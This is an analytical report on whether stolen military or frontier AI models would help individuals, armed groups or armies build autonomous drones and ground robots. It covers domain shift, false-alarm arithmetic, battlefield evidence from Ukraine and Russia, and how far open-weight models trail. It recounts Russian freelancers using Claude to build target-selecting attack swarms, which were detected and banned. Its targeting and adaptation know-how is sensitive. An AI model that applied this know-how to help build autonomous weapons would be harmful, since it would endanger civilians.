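Many consumer drones can be controlled only through an app or a fixed set of commands, and buyers can't load a new model onto them. Gorpynich's toy drone, for example, accepts simple text commands and sends back video, while Claude runs on another computer. Someone with a stolen vision model couldn't run it on such a drone. They could run it on the ground, but would then depend on the drone's own radio link.

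A drone assembled from separate parts usually has a flight controller that keeps it stable, and its builder can add a general-purpose computer that runs whatever software they load onto it. A copied model could run on this kind of drone. Such drones are common in Ukraine, where CSIS has documented recognition software that developers sell separately from the aircraft.

A drone with a capable computer may still prevent outsiders from changing its software. Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses Jetson Orin Nano Super computers in its fleet and can change their software, but somebody who found one of its drones might not be able to. Owners have modified closed drones before. The Russian "1001" software, for example, changed how DJI drones behaved, but that is a smaller step than running a new recognition model on hardware that the manufacturer chose for its own functions.

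Homemade ground robots are usually of the assembled kind, and they have more room for large computers. They don't have to stay in the air, so extra battery weight matters less, and they can stop and wait several seconds for an answer. NVIDIA sells its Thor modules to makers of humanoid robots. The 128-gigabyte version could hold a model with 200 billion weights at 4 bits each, with 28 gigabytes left over. That model is far larger than a small drone can manage, but only a fifth the size of the assumed frontier model.

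### The answer for each kind of military AI

Small vision models fit on cheap onboard computers. A 20-megabyte model takes up 0.25% of an 8-gigabyte computer's memory, so a cheap drone could hold several and still have nearly all of its memory free. Hardware limits don't prevent the reuse of these models, and they will become even less of an obstacle as onboard computers get faster.

The premise usually holds for autonomy software too, because its developers wrote it for a computer on a drone. Fitting it is harder when the new user's computer is smaller than the original. Maps need only storage, which is cheap, but the program may also run several models at once and keep recent images in working memory. NVIDIA reports that some robotics firms cut their memory use by up to 15 gigabytes and moved to a module half the size. This would be much harder for someone who copied a finished program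 from a wreck, because they wouldn't have the source code those firms had.

How much autonomy fits on a drone also depends on its task. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (October 2025) summarised a Kyiv Independent investigation that found full autonomy "well out of reach" because of the limited computing power a small drone can carry. But according to CSIS, Ukrainian technicians who examined Russia's V2U found enough onboard computing power for perception and decision-making software. Both findings can be true if "full autonomy" means doing everything a good pilot can do, since a drone needs far less computing power to search an area for a few types of object and attack one. The V2U has continued to fly despite causing civilian casualties.

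Frontier models do not fit today on any drone that an individual or armed group could plausibly use in large numbers, whatever the drone's price. Smaller language models do fit and could help a drone choose between simple plans, but they could not steer it around a power line. A stolen frontier model could control drones from a server for as long as the link lasted. Whoever held the model could also use it to write drone software or label training images for a small vision model, and that software or vision model would fit on the drone.

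## Whether a copied model works on a different drone or robot

A readable copy of a recognition model, run on a fast enough computer, draws labelled boxes around objects in pictures. To work on a different drone or robot, it must still label objects correctly in pictures from another camera, and other software must turn the boxes into movements of the new machine. Companies often move recognition software between drones, but they have the source code, the training images and the engineers who wrote it. Someone who copied a model from a server or a wreck may have none of these.

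### What the copy leaves behind

A model learns to recognise objects at the sizes, angles and colours in its training images. If a drone flies twice as high with the same lens, a truck that covered 40 by 20 pixels covers only 20 by 10. A wider lens also makes the truck smaller in the image, and a thermal camera records heat instead of visible light. CSIS reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre, but that probably doesn't apply to every camera. In May 2025, a Ukrainian developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

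The lens also affects flight control. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a box 100 pixels right of centre is about 11 degrees to the right if the lens covers 90 degrees, but only about 5 degrees if it covers 45. If the software is set for the wrong lens, the drone will turn by the wrong amount, even if the model recognises the object correctly.

A copied navigation program also needs the right maps and sensors. Steckler notes that visual navigation works best on aircraft that fly high, because they have plenty of satellite images to compare with their camera view. Low-flying FPV drones have no comparable images. The best methods combine several types of sensor, and a cheaper drone may lack some of them. One Russian swarm drone described by the Institute for the Study of War had a laser rangefinder and two other navigation systems besides its camera.

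Developers usually convert a model for one family of chips, but opposing sides sometimes use the same family. Steckler reports that both Russian and Ukrainian drones use Nvidia's Jetson computers, so a model taken from one side's drone may already be in a suitable format for the other's.

Some software is also designed to move between machines. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms sell standalone modules that fit machines ranging from small FPV drones to turrets on ground vehicles. Somebody who captured a working module would get a matching chip and perhaps the matching camera, but would still have to connect the module to a different flight controller. Even ZIR, which has the documentation, needs weeks to fit its own kit to a new type of drone.

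Updates are harder to replace. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and heat-masking cloaks, so the holder of an old copy has to collect and label new images to keep up. Retraining a model to fix one problem can also create others, which Steckler describes as a "seesaw effect". For example, training self-driving cars on crash data made them swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

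### Measuring domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the images or conditions a model was trained on and those it has to work on. It usually makes the model less accurate. If A(m, D) is the accuracy of model m on images of type D, the loss of accuracy is:

A(m, old images) − A(m, new images)

Part of this loss may have nothing to do with the model's training, because the new images may be harder for any model. A fairer test uses only the new images, and compares the copied model with one trained for them:

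A(model trained on new images, new images) − A(copied model, new images)

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) provides an example of the first comparison. It tested models that search for whatever object a user names in words, without training them further on aerial pictures. The score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of real objects found):

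F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The model LLMDet scored 0.53 on DIOR, a set of aerial images with clearly visible objects. A model that finds half of the objects and is right in half of its detections scores 0.5. On FAIR1M, where objects stand in dense clusters, the reported score was only 0.12. Although both sets are aerial, a good result on one is weak evidence of how a model will perform on the other.

Rewording the request, for instance by adding "aerial view of", did not close the gap. Performance improved 15-fold when the researchers cut the list of possible labels from 80 to those that applied to each picture, about three on average. The model Grounding DINO could therefore extract useful information from the images but often attached the wrong label. A drone in flight can't get the same benefit, because somebody would have to know what was in the picture to shorten the list.

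*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) makes the fairer comparison. Its images show drones filmed by thermal cameras, not the ground filmed from drones, but it measures how changing the camera affects a model's score. On images from an InfraTec camera, a model trained on InfraTec images scored 0.690 out of 1, while a model trained on images from a FLIR camera scored 0.459, about a third lower. On FLIR images, the InfraTec-trained model scored 0.614, only slightly below the FLIR-trained model's 0.625.

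Models trained on other image collections sometimes did better than local ones. On the FLIR images, models trained on two other collections scored 0.751 and 0.764, while the model trained for that camera scored 0.625. A copied model may therefore work well on an unfamiliar drone if its training images were better or more varied than any the new user could collect, which is a reason to worry about models trained on large amounts of war footage.

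Flying a few metres higher can make a model less accurate. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested software that matches an object seen from a drone with the same object seen from the ground. The software's first guess was right 36.0% of the time when the drone flew at 10 metres and 15.9% at 15 metres. An ordinary recognition model should lose less accuracy, because recognising a truck requires less detail than telling one individual object from another.

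*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in weather, street layouts, road networks and vehicle types among the reasons detectors trained in one region fail in another. The difference is larger for models trained on ordinary photographs. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that two standard detectors performed 30% and 50% worse on drone images than on ground-level images.

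### Six false alarms in ten minutes

Even a small error rate becomes a problem when a drone checks thousands of pictures. If a model wrongly reports a target in one of every 1,000 empty frames, a drone that checks 10 empty frames a second for 10 minutes will check 6,000 frames and raise six false alarms on average. The same model would look excellent in a test on single images, because it would be right on 99.9% of the empty ones.

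If the errors were independent, the drone would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm within 69 seconds and a 99.8% chance within the full 10 minutes. A one-way drone that attacked the first thing it identified as a target would then probably be lost before it came near a real one. This would be a problem even for a user indifferent to civilian casualties, because the drone would still be wasted.

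The number of false alarms depends just as much on how long the drone searches:

| False alarms per frame | Average number in 10 minutes | Average number in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Domain shift can raise a copied model's error rate. If a new camera raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the same flight produces 60 false alarms instead of 6. The holder can require a higher confidence score before the software reports a target, but the software will then miss more real targets. Choosing a good threshold takes labelled images from the new drone.

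Developers can also require the same detection in several frames in a row. This works well against random flicker but much less well against a rock that looks like a vehicle, because the rock is still there in the next frame. For the same reason, although false alarms average six per flight, one rock in view for 0.6 seconds may cause all six on one flight, and the next flight may have none.

### How onboard autonomy performs in the field

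In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Terminal guidance normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones. On quadcopters, crews struggled to bring the drone close enough to a target, and the software had trouble following moving targets. Both armies were putting much of their effort into fibre-optic drones instead, which keep a human pilot in control.

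CSIS had published more encouraging figures in March 2025, reporting that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS also calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is consistent with those ranges only if the starting rate was near 20%. The figures come largely from interviews with officials and manufacturers, and a drone could count as successful if it struck within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. They show that software can bring a drone to the right area after jamming cuts its link, but not that it can reliably choose the right object there.

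More drones now work together, though sources disagree about how common this is. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine and describes small groups of drones that use software from the firm Swarmer to decide among themselves which attacks first and when. Resilience Media, a defence technology publication, writes that most FPV drones in Ukraine still fly one by one under a lone operator. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated", according to Steckler. Small swarms do exist but don't seem typical, and deciding the order of attack is easier than deciding whether a target is a tank.

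Steckler found that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war were still far from autonomous as of August 2026. The best detectors that run on small computers performed roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions. Software also struggled with decisions that depend on context, such as telling a working vehicle from a destroyed one. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that software could not replace them. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows that Russia uses onboard target selection against cities, but it hit an apartment building on the way to its target.

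The Swedish strike test is the clearest recent demonstration. It took place in January 2026, and news of it spread that September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes how a small drone flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The drone was an ALMA, made by the arms maker BAE Systems. Its AI came from Scaleout, a spin-off from Uppsala University, according to the university's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). People defined the mission and started the system, and a pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene.

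As Amir reported, the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. A map can exclude most of the places where a false alarm could do harm. If it limits the search to 30 seconds instead of 10 minutes, a model that errs in 1 frame out of 1,000 produces 0.3 false alarms on average instead of six. The Hornet also switches on recognition only when it reaches a particular road, according to a Russian designer. This preparation requires knowing roughly where the targets are, which can't be learned from the model.

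One successful strike is also not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a test range has no enemy trying to deceive the camera. InternetUA adds that BAE's press release about the event did not mention the strike. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, already finds and attacks radar transmitters without a person choosing the target. But a radar emits a signal that reveals its position, which makes it much easier to identify than a camouflaged truck.

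### Why ground robots are harder

A drone flying above the trees and buildings can usually go straight ahead, but a ground robot has to assess every few metres of its path. Tall grass may be harmless or may hide a ditch, and a puddle may be 2 centimetres deep or 50. If the robot misjudges the ground and gets stuck, it may have no way to free itself.

The robot's camera also captures less information about the ground ahead than a drone's camera does from above, even though the robot is closer. For a camera half a metre above the ground, a one-metre strip that starts 10 metres ahead spans only about 0.26 degrees from front to back. For a drone looking straight down from 50 metres, the same strip spans about 1.15 degrees, more than four times as much.

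A recognition model from a drone works poorly on a ground robot because it learned what vehicles look like from above, while a ground robot sees their sides, often behind grass or walls. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* suggests how different the two views are. Software built to match them made the wrong first guess almost two-thirds of the time, even when the aerial view was from only 10 metres up. Flight software is even less useful to a ground robot because it can't choose a path around a ditch.

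Self-driving cars show how much data and equipment driving can require. Waymo's latest dataset contains over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and the cars have room for bulky sensors and batteries. Steckler points out that Waymo still uses remote workers to guide cars through difficult situations. Enabled Intelligence has about as many hours of footage from Ukraine, according to Hale, but aerial footage is little help in predicting whether a wheel will sink into mud. A military can accept more accidents than a taxi company can, and its robots may travel slowly, but they also have to work where there are no roads and where people are trying to stop them.

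### What military ground robots do

Ukraine uses ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and fire weapons. In December 2024, dozens of its ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. CSIS calls this Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines.

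People steered these robots by remote control throughout, so the operation shows that ground robots can replace soldiers in dangerous places, but not that they can operate autonomously. CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukrainian defence companies had left autonomous ground navigation largely unexplored. Steckler found that most unmanned systems are far from autonomous, and this finding covers ground vehicles too, so remote steering still seems to be normal in 2026.

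Steering a ground vehicle remotely is also difficult, because hills, trees and buildings block radio signals and a cable can snag. These problems give armies a strong reason to automate the driving, and other European countries are working on it. Forskning.no's *Disse robotene skal bryte gjennom fiendens linjer* (2026) reports that Norway and Sweden are testing operations in which ground vehicles work together with drones. The drones could give a ground vehicle the view from above that it lacks.

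On 29 October 2026 the Norwegian company UGV Defence demonstrated a heavy tracked robot, the FLEX L12, at a military camp. Nexithon Technologies' *FLEX L12 goes fully autonomous with five tonnes on its back* (2026) reports that the robot carried five tonnes without a driver along 1.7 kilometres of narrow forest track, through mud, water and boulders. UGV Defence says the robot navigates without satellite signals by building a map as it drives and tracking its position on it, and claims that up to 15 vehicles can travel in a convoy.

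This result is better than anything CSIS reported from Ukraine in 2025, but it comes from one course chosen by the maker. It also depends on the machine. A vehicle built to carry 12 tonnes can drive over rocks and branches that would stop or overturn a small homemade robot. If its software were copied onto a machine the size of a wheelbarrow, it would still classify those obstacles as passable.

### Legged robots and hobbyists' armed machines

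Wheeled and tracked robots stay upright without any computing, but a legged robot has to adjust its motors many times a second to avoid falling. A four-legged robot typically has 12 motors in its legs. Builders rarely need to solve this themselves, because commercial robots from companies such as Boston Dynamics and Unitree come with walking software. These robots can climb stairs and cross uneven ground, and on many models a programmer only has to send a direction and speed. Deciding where to go and recognising what is there are separate tasks.

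Robot-control models try to combine these tasks by taking camera images and an instruction in words and outputting movements directly. In February 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published the roughly 3 billion weights of one such model, π0. At 4 bits each, they take up about 1.5 gigabytes, so memory is not a major obstacle. The company found that 1 to 20 hours of new data were enough to adapt the model to a variety of tasks.

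Those tasks mostly involved robot arms handling objects, such as folding laundry. A model that outputs movements depends on the robot's body even more than a recognition model depends on its camera, because the same output numbers produce different motions on another arm. Training on those tasks also doesn't teach a model to cross a ploughed field. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that military systems combining images with language-based reasoning were still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

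Private individuals have put weapons on robots, but their machines showed little autonomy. In 2022 a Russian entrepreneur posted a video of a commercial robot dog firing a submachine gun, with the recoil pushing it around. In January 2025 an American hobbyist known as STS 3D showed a rifle on a motorised stand. An OpenAI model turned the hobbyist's spoken requests into commands for the stand. The hobbyist told the system where to aim, and the stand stayed in one place. OpenAI cut off the hobbyist's access.

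Both machines show that a private person can combine a weapon with a commercial robot or AI service. Neither had to cross rough terrain, find a target and tell it apart from bystanders. Short videos also leave out failed attempts. A homemade ground robot controlled by a person is a much more realistic threat than one running on copied military AI, and its builder doesn't need to steal a model.

### Whether AI tools and simulation make integration cheap

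Much of the work of moving a model to another machine is programming, which AI now does very well. AI coding tools can write the software that connects a camera, a model and a flight controller, then read the error messages and fix the code. Russian freelancers working on drones have already used such a tool. The shortage of programming skill that once protected the owners of copied models may therefore disappear.

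Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this on a commercial robot dog. The company split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and let only one use its model, Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other, and took about half as long on the tasks both finished. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, work that a copied model would also require. The experiment was small and Anthropic sells the tool, but coding models have improved a great deal since, so the advantage is probably larger now.

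Shared software also makes integration easier. Resilience Media reports on a live-fire test of Nemyx, a swarm program from the company Auterion that works on drones from different manufacturers. Any drone that already runs Auterion's system can join a swarm after a software upgrade. Auterion has also shown a swarm of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps. This is good evidence that one program can control different aircraft, including FPV and fixed-wing drones, but the manufacturers had adopted the same system in advance, and a thief would have to create that compatibility.

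Simulation has worked especially well for walking. In 2020 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and it then crossed mud, snow and rubble that the simulation had not included. The same method can produce a walking program for another robot without months of real-world falls, if the simulation accurately models that robot's body.

Artificial images help with recognition, but not as much. Fang and colleagues used an image generator to create training pictures that resembled a new region. Their detectors scored 4–23% better than detectors trained only on the original region. The method still needed aerial pictures from the new region, but their labels could be less detailed than a box around every vehicle, which reduced the labelling work.

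Scaleout makes the stronger claim that its models can adapt from desert to city within a day by using new sensor data, according to Гайдамашко (2026) in *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами*. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes Scaleout's partnership with AI Verse to combine artificial images with federated learning. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and shares the changes to the model, so the raw images can stay on the device.

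Adapting a small model in one day is plausible, but the claim comes from Scaleout, which sells the technology and gives no accuracy figures from before and after the adaptation. Scaleout also has the training software and a network of devices that share what they learn. Someone with a copy of one model has neither, so faster updates may widen the gap between the owner's version and the copy.

Developers still need field tests, even with coding tools and simulation. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 flight in 20 will produce a false alarm, a developer needs 59 independent test flights in a row without one. A state can test this way in combat. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." An individual with three drones can't learn much from failures at that rate, and an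 armed group risks discovery each time it tests.

Easier integration therefore removes the programming obstacle first and the need for new images and test flights last. It helps someone who starts with a freely available model as much as someone who has a copied one.

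## What stolen AI would add to what is freely available

A stolen model can work well on a new drone and still make little difference, if its holder could have got nearly the same result without it. Its added value is the difference between what a user can do with the stolen model and what the same user could do with published models, open autopilot software and commercial AI services:

added value = result with the stolen model − result without it

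The result can be any measure the user cares about, such as the share of flights in which a drone finds the right object. Suppose a group succeeds in 50% of its flights with a stolen model and would succeed in 40% with a published one, so the theft adds 10 percentage points. If a better published model later raises the 40% to 48%, the stolen model adds only 2 points, even though it hasn't changed.

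Measuring what stolen AI adds requires comparing what the same user could do with a stolen model and with a free one. Comparing a state that has a stolen model with a hobbyist who has a free one would mostly measure the difference between states and hobbyists.

### Two workshops

Two hypothetical workshops have the same drones, cameras, skills and budget. One has a vision model stolen from a military, while the other downloads a published model and adapts it with whatever footage it can find.

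A freely available model would soon perform about as well as a stolen one at recognising ordinary cars and trucks in the open. Published models already recognise them, and researchers have released aerial images that help a model adapt to the view from above. The stolen model would be much better at recognising particular types of armoured vehicle, especially damaged, half-hidden or camouflaged ones, because pictures of those are scarce.

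How long that lead lasts depends mainly on who gets new pictures. Suppose the stolen model finds 80% of camouflaged vehicles on the first day and the adapted model finds 50%. The table uses invented rates of change to show what could happen next.

| After the first day | Stolen model, points per month | Adapted model, points per month | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage changes, and only the adapting workshop retrains | −3 | +5 | Under 4 months |
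| Camouflage stays the same, and only the adapting workshop retrains | 0 | +5 | 6 months |
| Both workshops retrain on the same new pictures | +1 | +5 | 7.5 months |
| Camouflage changes, and neither workshop has new pictures | −3 | −3 | The lead remains while both get worse |

The same 30-point lead can disappear within four months or last indefinitely. It lasts longest when the users being compared are far from any battlefield and can't collect their own footage. A copy taken from a drone may also be difficult to retrain.

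### What armies build from published models

Russia's army is the best-documented example of one that builds on models published by others. CSIS found in April 2026 that Russian developers adapt Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China, and do not try to compete in frontier AI. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* also lists YOLO, a family of published vision models, some of them small enough for a drone.

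The V2U, which probably chooses its own targets, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a model from 2020. Russian engineers had to train it for the job and write the software around it, but they could get the underlying design without stealing it. Many versions of the Molniya have only terminal guidance, according to CSIS. A stolen recognition model would add nothing to these drones.

*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia has become a leader in military uses of machine learning, despite lagging in frontier models, because it invested in narrow applications. KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, notes that sanctions cannot stop Russia from exploiting openly available models. Using these models has a political drawback, though. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* warns that choices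 like that of T-Bank, a Russian bank that built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen, tie Russia to Chinese technology.

The evidence is stronger for vision than for language. Russian military writers place computer vision at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level technology readiness scale, from working prototypes to systems proven in use. They place text analysis at levels 1 to 3, which is early research. CSIS also bases part of its account of Russian language models on civilian job advertisements, and infers that the military will use the same tools.

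China's military has done something similar with DeepSeek. DroneXL (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, which describe DeepSeek's use in autonomous vehicles and drone swarms. Papers and patents show what engineers are working on, but many of those projects may never reach a military unit. According to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), American forces are also interested in published models because they can run them offline and adapt them.

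Armies can build useful systems without stolen models, though a stolen model might still be better. These armies also have footage and engineers that an individual lacks, so the case of a small Russian team is better evidence of what people with fewer resources can do.

### The Russian freelancers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a group that had used the company's model Claude to help program a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic believes they were a small team of freelancers in Russia, not a state organisation, who did civilian and military work. They had ties to a regional university and claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not confirm the funding.

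The team started the project in mid-May 2026 and called it "DronDoc" or "Serafim". Anthropic detected work on software to coordinate the drones, recognise targets and steer toward them. The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The team had also collected Ukrainian combat footage from the internet, sorted what it showed into "enemy" and "friendly", and trained a recognition model on it.

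Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group. The group's members had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the members and changed its safeguards. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August, so the team had at most about three and a half months.

The freelancers had loaded some of the software onto real circuit boards, but Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* notes that it is unclear whether they tested it in the field. Anthropic can see what people ask its model to do, but not whether a drone later flies. It has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misuse, although it also had to disclose that its product had helped.

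This team closely resembled the workshop that adapts a published model. It got its pictures from the internet and much of its programming from a commercial service. That service had improved quickly. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving drone software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

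If the team had used a stolen copy of Claude, nobody could have monitored its work or banned its accounts. But the team presumably still has whatever code was finished, because Claude saved it directly into the team's own files. The team could also continue with an open-weight model. Stealing a frontier model that is already on sale frees the user from the company's limits but doesn't add new abilities.

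### Footage that money cannot buy

The strongest reason to steal a small military model is its training data, such as Enabled Intelligence's 500,000 hours of war footage, which Hale reports is meant for drone swarms that find targets themselves. If the firm labelled one picture from each hour of footage, at a minute per picture, the labelling alone would take one person about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Someone who copied the finished model would not have to do this work.

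Combat videos posted online are a poor substitute for an army's own recordings in one respect. The people who post them presumably choose the ones in which a drone hits something, and cut out the long search beforehand. A recognition model also has to learn what an empty field looks like, because a drone's camera records thousands of empty frames for every target. An army's recordings include the searches and the misses. The advantage of a stolen model may therefore be fewer false alarms more than better recognition of tanks.

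Russia has worked to collect such recordings. In mid-2025 its defence minister ordered a single database of losses inflicted by drones, according to CSIS. The system links each pilot's footage to a personal number, which makes results harder to falsify. The recordings also go into training sets for AI. Another Russian system, Mushtra-E, retrains recognition models using only data from the user's own aircraft, so users don't have to send sensitive images elsewhere.

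Better training data seem to have improved Russia's Lancet drone. CSIS reports that its neural networks appear to have been retrained on larger and better datasets, and that it can reportedly aim for a vehicle's weak points instead of its centre. Much of this information comes from the manufacturer's side, and Ukrainian specialists doubted that one publicised strike was autonomous.

Owning footage doesn't guarantee a good model. The manager of a US Army AI project said in 2024 that the data was scattered and unlabelled, and the US Navy was capturing only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produced, according to Steckler. Adding footage also brings diminishing returns, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. Steckler cites studies suggesting that the kind of vision model usually fitted to drones has stopped improving much on leading benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published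 a fair comparison between a model trained on military recordings and one trained on internet footage, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Russian intelligence apparently thinks guarded drone software is worth stealing. Anthropic reports that hackers it connects with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, stole a complete software development kit (the tools engineers use to build on a product) for a drone's vision system. They spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned how it was designed, which suppliers it depended on and what its maker planned to release next.

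Anthropic does not say that the kit contained a trained model. Most of what the hackers reportedly learned would help Russia compete with the product or disrupt its supply chain, rather than run a copy. Still, Russia sought a foreign drone's software even though it builds its own drones from published models, which is some evidence that theft adds something.

### Jamming and camouflage

Tuning against countermeasures is harder to get for free than basic recognition. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could write flight software for a simulated drone. In one test, the drone had to reach a vehicle marked in its first camera picture. The models could revise their code after each attempt.

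| Model | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | All nine settings together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

Dull colours defeated every model except Opus 5, which succeeded in 8% of attempts. No model could consistently handle camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. In a separate navigation test, Kimi K3 flew well with an accurate satellite signal but ended more than 100 metres from its destination when the signal was jammed or falsified. Opus 5 finished within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal dropped out. It also did badly when the signal drifted slowly from the true position.

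The models worked alone, without internet access or a library of finished software, so a competent engineer with published code should do better. Anthropic calls the results a floor. They still suggest where military software would add most. A developer with recordings of real jamming and camouflage can test against both, while someone starting from a chatbot and a simulator has to guess what the enemy will do.

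That advantage has limits. Terminal guidance already deals with jamming near the target, and a Ukrainian startup sells it as a $300 module, according to Steckler. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, so a model tuned to resist older methods may fail against new ones.

### Whether large models favour the great powers

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a newsletter essay, argues that cheap AI drones help weaker armies only for now. Today's drones use narrow software for vision and navigation, which almost anyone can afford. The essay predicts that large language models will take over planning whole missions. These models need good information to make good decisions, and the United States and China collect far more of it than anyone else, from satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies.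 The American system Maven, for instance, had 179 live data feeds in 2024. The essay concludes that military power would return to the two superpowers.

If this is right, it is a reason to expect less from stolen models, because a copy doesn't include the information feeds. Those feeds would be the asset the great powers guard most effectively, since one theft wouldn't give anyone continuing access to them.

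The essay reports no trial of such drones, and GovAI does not expect models as capable as today's frontier models to fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Such a drone would still need a radio link to receive its satellite data. A group looking for one kind of vehicle in one town may not need much of that data. The argument is more convincing for a war across a whole region, where choosing among thousands of possible targets is a large part of the work.

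Even if stolen AI gives a real advantage, it may not last. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that cheap drones first helped Ukraine against a stronger opponent, but the benefit shrank once both sides had them. It adds that people can copy model weights across the world, whereas drones need factories, supplies, operators and maintenance.

### How far free models trail

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in most of 2025.

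The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. The open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

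This lag would leave a thief little time. Someone who stole a frontier model on its release day and needed three months to set it up and build something with it would have one to four months before a free model caught up. The lead would matter even less to a large army. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites similar estimates of three to seven months for Chinese models and says armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage.

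The lag measured for open-weight models in hacking applies only partly to drones, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it. Hacking consists of text and code, and a computer can check at once whether an attack worked, so developers can give open-weight models endless practice. Training a model to recognise camouflaged vehicles requires pictures of them. Nobody has published a comparable lag for military vision models, because the best ones are secret. A model trained on guarded footage could stay ahead for years if no similar footage became public, but a leak of the footage could end that lead in a week.

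The figures apply better to programming, which is the main use a drone builder would have for a stolen frontier model. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in results. In the Anthropic drone tests, the newest open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached the vehicle less than a tenth as often as Opus 5. The lag may also have grown. AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026, and closed models have improved a great deal since.

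Free models could become better than guarded ones for use on board drones. A military can run a model on a drone only if the model's developer allows it. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon keeps its models in the cloud and off battlefield hardware, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable systems that anyone can download. If American companies keep their best models in data centres, the best general-purpose model that can run on an American drone could be worse than a free Chinese one. Someone who recovered the American model from a wrecked drone would then gain nothing from it.

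That possibility concerns language models and other general-purpose systems, not small recognition models, which militaries and their contractors train themselves. It would disappear if American companies published stronger models or let the military run their best ones on drones.

### What each kind of user would gain

An individual would gain little from stolen AI. Published models already recognise ordinary vehicles and people, and a commercial AI service can help with the programming until the company detects the misuse. A stolen military model would be better at identifying types of armoured vehicle, but most individuals will never encounter these. A stolen frontier model would need a large server, and a freely available model would be similarly free from monitoring.

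An armed group could gain more from a stolen vision model than any other user, if its enemy's equipment appears in the training footage. Many countries use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a model trained in Ukraine could be useful in other wars. Armed groups may have no way to film hundreds of hours of enemy vehicles themselves, so a group with a stolen model could keep its lead over one with a published model.

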